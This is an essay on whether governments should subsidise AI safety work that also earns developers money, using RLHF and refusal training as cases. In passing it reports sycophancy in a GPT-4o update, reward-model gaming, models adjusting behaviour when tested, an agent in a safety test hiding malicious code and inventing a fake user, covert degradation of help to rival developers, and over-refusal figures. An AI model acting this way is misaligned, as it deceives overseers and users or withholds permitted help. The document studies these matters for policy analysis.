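# AI safety work that also makes money: should it be subsidised?

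## What a safety subsidy is meant to buy, and three ways to read the overlap

AI safety research aims to reduce the harm artificial intelligence can do, from giving wrong medical advice to helping someone build a weapon. Developers, the companies that train and sell advanced AI models, do a good deal of this research, and some of it also makes their products easier to sell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Refusal training trains a model to decline harmful requests. Reliability work makes a model's answers correct more often or gets it to flag uncertain answers. Researchers have developed or defended all three as safety measures, and all three can make customers more willing to pay for a chatbot. Such work is dual-purpose, meaning that it reduces some risk to others and also raises the developer's profit.

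Recent proposals for a US tax credit would have the government share the cost of safety research, which would make the overlap between safety work and commercial work a question of public money. Any such subsidy needs rules for which spending qualifies. If the rules cover research that makes models safer, a developer can truthfully claim its RLHF budget, even if it would have spent all of that money without the government's help. How much this matters depends on what the subsidy is meant to buy.

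### Why governments pay for private research

Rao and Simcoe report in *Tax Incentives for Research & Development* that American businesses spent $824 billion on research and development (R&D) in 2024. They argue, as most economists do, that this is too little. A company can patent what it learns or keep it secret, but rivals still copy much of it, and outsiders apply it to problems the company never had in mind. Economists call these effects spillovers. When a company decides whether a project is worth its cost, it counts the private return, which is the value it captures itself. It has no reason to count the external benefit, which is the value that goes to people other than the company and its customers.

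The return to society from R&D seems to be much larger than the return to the firm. Estimates typically put it at two to four times as large, according to *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report. Firms racing towards the same invention can together spend too much on it, but the studies the report reviews find that the spillovers outweigh this.

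A government can respond by choosing and funding projects itself, or it can offer a tax credit. Under a tax credit, the company picks the project, pays for it, and takes a percentage of the cost off its tax bill. Rao and Simcoe see an advantage in letting companies choose, since they may know more than officials do about what a line of research will cost and yield. But this freedom also causes most of the difficulty with dual-purpose work, because companies will choose profitable projects.

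For AI safety, the external benefit has two parts. The first is ordinary spillover, as when a developer works out how to test a model for dangerous abilities and its competitors borrow the method. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), an employee of an AI insurance company, suspects that spillovers are holding back exploratory safety research, the kind that may need scientific breakthroughs. Trout does not include RLHF in that category, since developers now mostly make marginal improvements to it.

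The rest of the external benefit is harm that does not happen. Much of the harm from AI falls on third parties, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, lists among the market failures that make AI risks hard to manage. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when the harm is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace back to them. The report gives the example of a system that lets people make sexual images of someone without that person's consent, where the price of the product does not reflect the harm to the victim. Competition weakens the incentive further, since a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. It is also unclear whether existing liability law can make developers pay afterwards.

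Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but *Racing to Safety*, by the law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, goes from this diagnosis to recommending a subsidy. They write that AI developers invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe, because developers collect the rewards of power while society bears the gravest risks. The usual remedy for a company that harms bystanders is to make it pay, through liability or a tax. They think such tools are largely out of reach in the United States, where policymakers fear handicapping only American firms, so they want the government to pay for safety instead.

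On this argument, the subsidy should buy safety work that benefits outsiders and that developers would not have paid for themselves. Dual-purpose work can easily benefit outsiders but still be work that developers would have paid for anyway.

### Relabeling and windfalls

People who object to these subsidies often treat two complaints as one. The first is relabeling, in which a company falsely describes ordinary spending as qualifying research to collect the money. For example, a developer might book the salaries of its billing-software team as safety research. The best-known estimate of relabeling under an ordinary research incentive comes from a Chinese programme that cut a company's income tax once its reported R&D passed a set share of sales. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 24.2% of the reported R&D was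 really other spending, most likely administrative costs. The paper also found that modest spillovers would still justify the programme. Rao and Simcoe treat the estimate as a likely upper bound for countries with weaker incentives and stronger auditing.

A windfall is a subsidy for work that the company would have done without it. A company can receive one even if it describes its work accurately. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on RLHF, documents the work properly, and shows that the model now gives fewer harmful answers. If it would have spent the $10 million anyway, a subsidy makes the public pay for something it would have got for free.

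GAO's *Tax Policy* (2009), a study of the US research credit by Congress's audit office, distinguishes the additional spending a credit causes from the windfall a company receives for spending it would have done anyway. A credit changes behaviour only when it leads a company to take on a project it would otherwise have rejected. In GAO's example, a company would spend $1,000 on research without a credit and adds $100 because of a flat 20% credit. The government gives up $220 in tax, $200 of it for research the company had already planned. Congress has tried to avoid this by paying only for research above a base level, but the Congressional Research Service (CRS) concludes that the current US credit targets additional spending no better than a flat credit would.

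The two faults call for different remedies. An auditor with access to payroll records and project files has a fair chance of catching the billing team. But the same auditor could read every document the developer owns and still not find the windfall, because that depends on what the developer would have done without the credit. Tighter definitions of safety research also do little to prevent the windfall if the work really is safety research.

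Relabeling and windfalls also do different damage. When a developer relabels other work, such as billing, as safety, the public gets no safety for its money. A windfall alone moves money from taxpayers to shareholders for safety work that does exist, so the loss is the cost of raising the tax plus whatever else the government could have bought. Relabeled spending nearly always brings a windfall too, because the developer would have paid for the work anyway. But a windfall can occur without relabeling, so evidence of one doesn't prove that anyone lied.

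### A test with four numbers

Suppose a project costs *c*, returns *v* to the developer and *e* to others, and the government offers a credit at rate *s*. After the credit the developer's own outlay is (1 − *s*)*c*. Then:

- the developer does the project anyway if *v* is at least *c*;
- the project is additional if *v* lies between (1 − *s*)*c* and *c*;
- the project is worth doing for society if *v* + *e* is at least *c*.

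Customers may also gain more from a better product than they pay for it. The test excludes this surplus because almost any product improvement produces some, so it isn't a reason to subsidise safety in particular.

Suppose a project costs $10 million and brings others $20 million of benefit. A 25% credit, the rate that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in its *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), cuts the developer's cost to $7.5 million. Whether the developer then goes ahead depends entirely on *v*.

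| Return to the developer (*v*) | Developer's result without the credit | Developer's result with a 25% credit | Lowest rate that changes the decision | Net value to society (*v* + *e* − *c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12m | gains $2m | gains $4.5m | none needed | $22m |
| $8m | loses $2m | gains $0.5m | 20% | $18m |
| $3m | loses $7m | loses $4.5m | 70% | $13m |

At *v* = 12 the developer would go ahead without the credit, so the $2.5 million is a windfall. At *v* = 8 the credit turns a loss into a small profit, and society gets a project it would otherwise have missed. At *v* = 3 the credit is too small to change the developer's decision. The project is still well worth doing for society, but the government would have to cover 70% of the cost for the developer to break even.

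A rate like 70% need not be extravagant. Rao and Simcoe make the same point with a smaller example. If an investment costs $10 and is worth $4 to the firm and $20 to society, the government should be willing to put in $6. A credit can be good policy even when it costs the Treasury more than the private money it draws in, provided the external benefit is large enough.

However, the external benefit doesn't affect the developer's decision. If outsiders gained only $1 million from the $8 million project, the 25% credit would still lead the developer to go ahead, but the work would cost $10 million and be worth only $9 million to the developer and outsiders combined. The spending would be additional, but society would be better off without it.

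As the rate of a flat credit rises from zero, the first projects to become profitable are therefore those with *v* just under *c*, regardless of how much they benefit the public. CRS says of research subsidies in general that firms will pick the investments with the highest after-tax private returns, which are not necessarily the ones with the highest social returns. In AI safety, a modest flat credit reaches work with a decent commercial payoff but not work that protects third parties and sells nothing.

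Raising the rate for everyone brings about more projects but costs more. Suppose a developer has exactly the three projects in the table. At 25% it carries out two of them, and the government pays $5 million to bring about one extra project. At 70% it carries out all three, and the government pays $21 million to bring about two extra projects. Each project receives $7 million, which is pure windfall for the first, $5 million more than the second needed, and exactly what the third needed. A government that could see *v* would have paid $9 million for the same result. With external benefits of $20 million per project, even the $21 million may be worth paying.

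It can't see *v*. The developer knows more but is often guessing too, since the commercial value of a safety technique may become clear only after the product is on sale.

### Three claims about dual-purpose work

The harshest reading of the overlap is that the subsidy pays for relabeling. On this view, much of what developers would submit as safety work is ordinary product development, and *e* is close to zero. Eyal and Arbel (2025) already complained of "safety-washing" by the industry in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, an earlier version of the *Racing to Safety* article. A project that lowers no measurable risk to anyone outside the developer and its customers would be good evidence for this view. If a developer's accounts show that reported safety spending jumps when a credit arrives and another category drops by a similar amount, the same people are most likely doing the same jobs.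 Showing that the work made money would not be enough, because profitable work can also protect people.

On another reading, the safety benefit is real and the overlap is tolerable, because the additional work is worth the total bill even though the government pays some windfalls. Supporting this reading requires evidence about *e* and about how developers respond to the credit. With the numbers above, eight claims cost the government $20 million, which equals the external benefit of one project. The scheme therefore covers its cost if at least one claim in eight is additional, counting every credit dollar as lost. If the external benefit were $5 million per project, half the claims would have to be additional.

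For ordinary R&D, two literature reviews that Rao and Simcoe cite estimate about one dollar of extra research for each dollar of tax forgone. At a 25% rate, a quarter of the claimed spending would then be additional, which is above the one-in-eight threshold but well below one in two. That may be too high for AI, because small firms account for much of the response. In the only multi-country study in their survey, the smallest firms were almost three times as responsive as the large ones, apparently because small firms find it harder to raise money. The leading AI developers are large by ordinary measures, but Trout notes that many of them run at enormous losses, so it is hard to say which group they resemble. The bigger gap in the evidence is *e*. The $20 million figure is invented, and no one has a good way to measure the real one for a given safety project.

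The remaining reading is that this work needs no subsidy, because customers already pay for it and *v* is above *c*. Trout argues that safety investment is hard to separate from product quality, so competition should lead companies to invest plenty in safety where failures are frequent and customers feel them. Trout does not extend this to rare catastrophes, because preventing one brings no reliable advantage over competitors.

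AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* gives a similar example from the car industry. Ford scaled back its safety campaign, while Volvo saw that buyers cared about safety and built one of the industry's best-known brands on it. The article still proposes tax credits, although Volvo's success suggests that safety can be profitable without them. The best defence of the credits is that companies act on the returns they expect, and Ford expected very little. But if the problem is that companies underrate the demand for safety, or that buyers can't tell which product is safe, a government might do better to raise *v* than to lower *c*. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends policies broadly of this kind, covering transparency, liability, insurance and procurement, to align market demand for safety with commercial incentives.

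The most direct support for this reading is a record of developers doing the work at scale before anyone offered to subsidise it. The reading is also stronger if competitors in countries without a credit do the work too, and if spending barely changes when a credit is introduced. But even a long record shows only that developers will pay for the amount they have been doing, which may be less than the amount that would be best for everyone else.

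## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: from safety project to product

How much a developer will pay for a safety technique can change within a few years. A subsidy for RLHF would have bought something quite different in 2017 than at the end of 2022. In 2017, the researchers who developed RLHF were using it to teach simulated robots and programs that played Atari games, and they hoped it would help keep future AI systems from pursuing the wrong goals. By the end of 2022, OpenAI was using it to train ChatGPT.

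### How RLHF works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that is good at continuing a document but often poor at doing what a user asks. RLHF is a second, much smaller round of training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, its largest language model at the time, into a model called InstructGPT. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 only produced more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

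OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, many of which customers had typed into the company's test page. It then trained GPT-3 to copy these answers.

Writing good answers is slow, and people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. The contractors therefore also compared answers that the model had produced. They ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. For a pair in which a contractor preferred answer A to answer B, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

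loss = −log σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

Here *r* is the reward, and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)) turns the gap between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers A. If the reward model scores A one point above B, it predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers A, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores B one point above A, the loss is 1.31. Training reduces the average loss over all the pairs, which gradually brings the scores into line with the contractors' choices.

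Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes an answer to a customer's prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The algorithm doesn't maximise the score alone, though. It maximises

*r*(answer) − β log(*p* / *q*)

where *p* is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, *q* is the probability that it gave before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model has become ten times as likely to give an answer, the penalty is about 2.3β.

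OpenAI needed this penalty because a reward model only roughly predicts which answers people prefer. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors they had not been trained on about 70% of the time. With enough training, a model can learn to give answers that the reward model scores highly but people would dislike. The penalty limits this by keeping the model close to where it started. But the procedure doesn't check whether answers are true or safe, so RLHF makes a model safer only if the raters reward safe answers and the model doesn't learn some other way to score highly.

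### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning, a programmer normally writes a formula for the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that it is unclear how to write one for a task such as scrambling an egg, and that a system trained on a rough approximation may score well without doing what anyone wanted. The paper connects this to the worry that AI systems will have objectives that differ from ours. A person could score the system's behaviour directly, but such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far too much for anyone to watch.

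The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, trained a reward model on a small sample instead. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, which took at most five hours per task. The system learned most of the games and robot movements without seeing the real score, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach it new behaviour such as a backflip. The team also found that collecting feedback throughout training kept the system from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, so the problem of gaming the score was already visible in the first experiments.

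None of this was close to a product. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, later recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements. He expected the basic method to fail eventually, for example when people can't tell whether an action will have good consequences, or when a system behaves well only until it can get away with behaving badly. He wanted to get the method working so that people would start on those problems. He planned a version for language models by mid-2018, but OpenAI's team didn't finish its first one until 2019. After a follow-up project, the method looked ready for commercial use.

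InstructGPT was that commercial use, and customers had good reason to like it. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to compare its answers with GPT-3's on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The contractors preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt.

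The training also took little computing. Reinforcement learning for the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days and the imitation stage took 4.9, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second.) Ouyang and colleagues made a commercial case for alignment work, concluding that investing in the alignment of existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers cared about.

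The gains in safety were more mixed. In tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but not without that request, and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxicity. It was no less biased. During training the contractors put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm, so InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when doing so could hurt someone. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) acknowledged that training a model to follow instructions may make it easier to misuse. Most of the measured improvement therefore went to OpenAI's customers, and the benefit to everyone else, *e*, was much less certain.

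RLHF also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Researchers call this an alignment tax. OpenAI's team recovered most of the lost performance by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning, but the model still lagged on a few of the tests. The team cared about the loss because developers are less likely to adopt a safety method that makes a model worse at tasks people want done. An alignment tax lowers *v*, and here the developer's own engineers raised *v* again without a subsidy.

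In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for paying programmers, which it described as the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. ChatGPT followed on 30 November. OpenAI trained it with the same methods, adding conversations in which contractors played both the user and the assistant (OpenAI, 2022). The company credited RLHF with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful answers. It also admitted that ChatGPT was often long-winded, partly because the people ranking its answers preferred longer ones that looked more thorough.

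### The 2023 dispute over what RLHF was worth

After ChatGPT's success, some people in AI safety argued that RLHF had done harm by making models more profitable and so bringing dangerous capabilities closer. Christiano published a defence of his work in 2023, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, challenged it in the comments. They disagreed about how much RLHF was worth to developers and whether developers would have arrived at it without the safety researchers. They weren't discussing subsidies, but whether a subsidy is a windfall depends on the same two questions.

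Christiano thought that RLHF was not yet important to revenue. Imitating good answers worked nearly as well, he wrote, and cruder methods could fix many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but by then developers would have every reason to use it anyway. Ouyang and colleagues lend some support to that last point, noting in 2022 that companies already commonly trained models on human data to suit their own products. Christiano also thought that holding RLHF back would have achieved little, because people would have underestimated language models for longer and investment would have grown faster once they realised their mistake. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

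Christiano argued that the benefit was an earlier start on harder problems. Few people will study how RLHF fails, or be able to test their theories about it, until someone has built a working version. More ambitious proposals also depend on learning from expensive human judgements. One of them is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person decide who is right. But Christiano did not defend all work called RLHF. He wanted people to stop treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment, and to ask which important failure a given project would help fix.

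Habryka found the claim about revenue baffling so soon after ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to around $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he attributed most of its success to RLHF. He had been arguing for two years that RLHF removed a commercial bottleneck, because it let developers control a chatbot in detail and stop it from saying controversial things, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. He also doubted that others would have developed it. Apart from OpenAI, the only capabilities-focused laboratory he knew of that had built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked.

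DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow also learned from human feedback, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. But DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, and Geoffrey Irving, who had built up OpenAI's team for applying RLHF to language models, had since moved to DeepMind. Sparrow therefore gives Christiano only limited support, because Habryka was asking for an example from a company without such ties.

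Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was free and easy to use, OpenAI had trained it to talk with the public instead of serving programmers, and most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought that training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect to RLHF. Two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison. VentureBeat reported that text-davinci-002 learned by imitating demonstrations and highly rated answers, while its successor, text-davinci-003, used RLHF. Christiano judged the difference between them real but modest. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two releases, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

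Christiano and Habryka disagreed less about the money once it was clear what Habryka was counting. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano estimated that such an increase would bring forward AI with human-level general abilities by one or two weeks, and that the release of ChatGPT as a whole had done so by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that the extra money would go more directly into advanced AI, and that there was some chance a race between large companies would matter far more than the sums involved. These are all guesses. Another participant thought Habryka's total was inflated and expected about $50 billion from the major companies, which would make $10 billion a much larger share.

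In February 2023 Habryka drew another argument from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which had been aggressive towards users. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, using only example conversations. Habryka argued that if this was right, the next-best method had produced a chatbot that no company could sell. Others blamed careless training, because Bing's chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. I hesitate to put much weight on this comparison, since even the training method is a guess.

 

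Still, another commenter argued that RLHF, compared with imitation, may improve a chatbot's good answers only modestly while preventing many more of the bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot to the public cares a great deal about bad answers. If the commenter is right, the safety effect was what made the product fit to sell.

Habryka's and Christiano's positions both imply that developers did not need a tax credit for RLHF by the time ChatGPT was released in 2022. If Habryka was right, *v* was enormous, and if Christiano was right, developers would have adopted RLHF as soon as it was profitable.

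The disagreement matters more for the earlier years. One critic told Christiano that if developers would have done RLHF anyway, his work had achieved nothing. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters. A subsidy can likewise be useful by bringing work forward. But if Habryka is right, *e* could be negative, because a technique that hastens dangerous AI harms everyone. A government that paid to have RLHF sooner would then have brought forward this harm as well as the safety benefits.

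### When a high score is not a safe answer

RLHF is commercially valuable because it trains models towards what users like, and users sometimes like things that are bad for them. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

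OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the mistake. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the users' response and later called that decision "the wrong call".

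The thumbs-up training was literally reinforcement learning from human feedback, so a tax credit that accepted all RLHF would have helped pay for both the signal that made the model more agreeable and the work of correcting it. But OpenAI reversed the update within days without a subsidy. Much of the harm fell on its users, whom it had commercial reasons to look after, and the fault was easy to see once millions of people had the model.

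A model that has learned to game its grading is harder to catch. In November 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a series hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the two researchers called RLHF a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it rewards a model for scoring well and not for really wanting to help. Christiano's example came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a task. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable. The model put the task ahead of what its developers would have wanted, but the episode doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

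Christiano also warned that models can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, more human feedback may teach a model to look safe to the people grading it. Critics made a similar point in 2023, when they said that RLHF covers up problems. Christiano replied that researchers could still study models trained without it, and that RLHF made it easier to produce realistic failures to study. He expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Christiano helped invent RLHF and recently joined OpenAI's board, so he has no obvious motive for criticising RLHF, although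 he also heads a non-profit that works on alignment.

The good behaviour of current models is weak evidence against this worry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed that rating in October 2026 and thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

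Alignment training includes more than RLHF, so we can't infer from METR's judgement how much RLHF contributes. But the judgement does mean that a developer can't cite the absence of catastrophes as proof that its RLHF budget has a large external benefit. The benefit is easier to defend for everyday harms, such as false or abusive answers, but those are also the faults that customers notice.

### The subsidy test in 2017 and in 2026

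In 2017 *v* was close to zero. OpenAI had no chatbot to improve, and most researchers doubted that the method would ever be practical. The possible benefit to others was large, because RLHF might lead to research on more dangerous failures. This resembles the $3 million project in the earlier table, which would not go ahead even with a 25% credit. If an RLHF project had cost $1 million and been expected to bring the developer $100,000, the government would have had to cover 90% of the cost for the developer to break even. OpenAI was also still a non-profit and owed little or no income tax, so a research grant would have suited it better than a tax credit.

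Even a grant would have been unnecessary for the 2017 paper, since OpenAI and DeepMind paid for that work without one. A grant might have paid for another team, perhaps at a university, or sped up progress. Christiano's plans for language models ran well behind schedule, and the work required a lot of new infrastructure, so more money and staff could plausibly have helped. But an official would have had to choose RLHF over other proposals when most of the experts thought it wouldn't work.

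By January 2022 OpenAI no longer needed persuading to train its models with human feedback. The contractors strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, and the extra training used less than 2% of the computing that pretraining had. A credit for the same work now would mostly pay companies for what they would do anyway, even if they didn't relabel other work as safety.

A credit might still lead developers to do somewhat more RLHF, but they would choose the extra work for its private return, which could easily mean more training on what users enjoy. The GPT-4o update illustrates the risk of subsidising such training.

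Subsidies would be better spent on related research. In 2023 Christiano listed work that he thought would address real failures of RLHF. It included training models to answer correctly where people can't easily judge the answer, finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers, and deliberately creating small examples of deceptive behaviour to study. Some of this is of little use to customers today. But Christiano expected improvements to human feedback to keep making AI more useful, and a grader that catches a coding agent cheating on its tests would also help a developer sell the agent.

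The line between the two kinds of work will therefore keep moving, and a subsidy that lists qualifying techniques by name will become outdated. A list drawn up in 2017 could reasonably have included RLHF. Unless someone had removed RLHF from the list, the subsidy would have covered part of the cost of training ChatGPT five years later.

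## Refusal training: who is protected, the seller or the public?

Refusal training protects both the developer and the public. It seems easier to defend as safety work than RLHF, because it makes a model less useful to some of the people who want to use it, and a developer would seem to have little reason to pay for that. But answering many of the requests that a chatbot declines would embarrass the developer or hurt its customers, so refusing them is good business. Answering others would mostly hurt strangers. A subsidy for refusal training in general would cover both kinds of refusal.

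### How a model learns to refuse

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI describe how the company trained its o1 and o3 models. The company writes a policy for each kind of sensitive request, such as illegal activity, erotic content or private data. It gives a model a request and the relevant policy, and tells it to consult the policy before answering. A second model removes answers that break the policy. OpenAI then trains on the remaining examples with the policy text removed, so the model learns to apply the rules without seeing them. Finally, the company uses reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on whether the model refused correctly.

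Developers often add filters, also called classifiers, which are separate models that check requests and answers. A filter estimates how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category, and the developer chooses the score above which to block it. According to *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), a flagged request in Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, pauses the chat and Claude Opus 4.8 takes over.

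Even an accurate filter can block more harmless requests than harmful ones, because attackers are rare. Suppose a model receives a million requests about software security and 1,000 come from attackers. A filter that catches 95% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will block 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. If engineers cut the false alarms to 0.1%, the filter blocks only 999 harmless requests. Customers would be much happier, but the filter would stop no more attacks than before. The developer could instead use the better filter to catch more attackers, by lowering the score at which it blocks a request. The same engineering can therefore benefit customers or outsiders, depending on where the developer sets that score.

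Refusal training has a similar difficulty with subjects like biology, where the same facts are useful to students and to people planning an attack. It taught o3 to judge the user's apparent intent, and Yuan and colleagues show that o3 could answer one question in full and refuse another that asked for the same information.

OpenAI's replacement, called safe completions, judges the answer instead. The model learns to answer harmless requests fully, to give only general information where details could be dangerous, and otherwise to decline with an explanation and a safer suggestion. During reinforcement learning, it receives

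reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A seriously dangerous answer has a safety score of 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, which gives 0.1. A refusal with useful alternatives might earn 0.6. The formula does allow some trading, though. A mild violation with a safety score of 0.7 and a helpfulness score of 0.9 would earn 0.63, slightly more than the perfectly safe refusal.

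OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time, against 30% for the refusal model. On 620 prompts about biological risks, safe completions matched refusal training on safety and scored about half a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. Safe completions did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe.

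OpenAI used the method in GPT-5. Among GPT-5's unsafe answers about biology, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training method can't explain the whole difference. In the controlled comparison, answers were clearly more helpful to users, but the gain in safety was small. OpenAI didn't need a subsidy to want this result. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that also moves beyond bare refusals.

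### Who would bear the harm

Suppose a bank uses a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot abuses a customer or confidently gives medical advice it isn't qualified to give, the customer suffers, the bank is embarrassed and the developer may lose the contract. The developer therefore has a strong private reason to train the model to decline. Habryka made this argument about controversial answers.

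The developer's incentives are much weaker when someone asks for help with a biological weapon or an attack on a hospital's computers. The victims have no contract with the developer, and the attacker may be a satisfied customer. A scandal could still hurt the developer, so *v* isn't zero, but it is probably far below the harm a refusal prevents.

Some refusals protect both the seller and the public. Hate speech, private addresses and sexual images of real people can damage the seller's reputation, but the main victim is often someone who never used the product. A developer will probably take most care over the cases that would reach the newspapers.

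Safeguards can also protect a developer from its competitors. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the model card for Fable 5, Anthropic's published description of the model. The card describes safeguards against distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. It also describes measures that make Fable 5 less helpful to people building rival frontier models, without telling them. Anthropic says it wants to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms of service. If those developers are also careless, slowing them down might protect the public. But almost any company would try to stop its product from being used to build a competing one. A developer that claimed this work as protection against misuse would come close to relabeling commercial protection as safety work.

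### What refusals cost the seller

A model that refuses too much annoys paying customers. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Tests for it began with *XSTest* (2023), which pairs safe questions with similar unsafe ones. One variant of Meta's Llama 2 wouldn't explain how to blow up a balloon. *XSTest* attributes such refusals to models reacting too strongly to particular words. *OR-Bench* (2024) tests models on harmless prompts that look like dangerous instructions.

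Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models with public weights, using both sets of prompts and two others. They measured how often each model refused harmless requests and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. These are some of the results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
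| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across the 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (*r* = −0.03). Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones, while Qwen did well on both. A subsidy that rewarded developers for more refusals could therefore pay for a worse product without protecting anyone. The models are older and well behind the best of 2026. The two AI judges that graded the answers also often disagreed about which answers were harmful, though they agreed much more closely about over-refusal.

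Newer kinds of model still have this problem. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take spoken requests and found that Qwen3-Omni refused 48.80% of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.40%. All the models refused less often when they also received a written description of the background.

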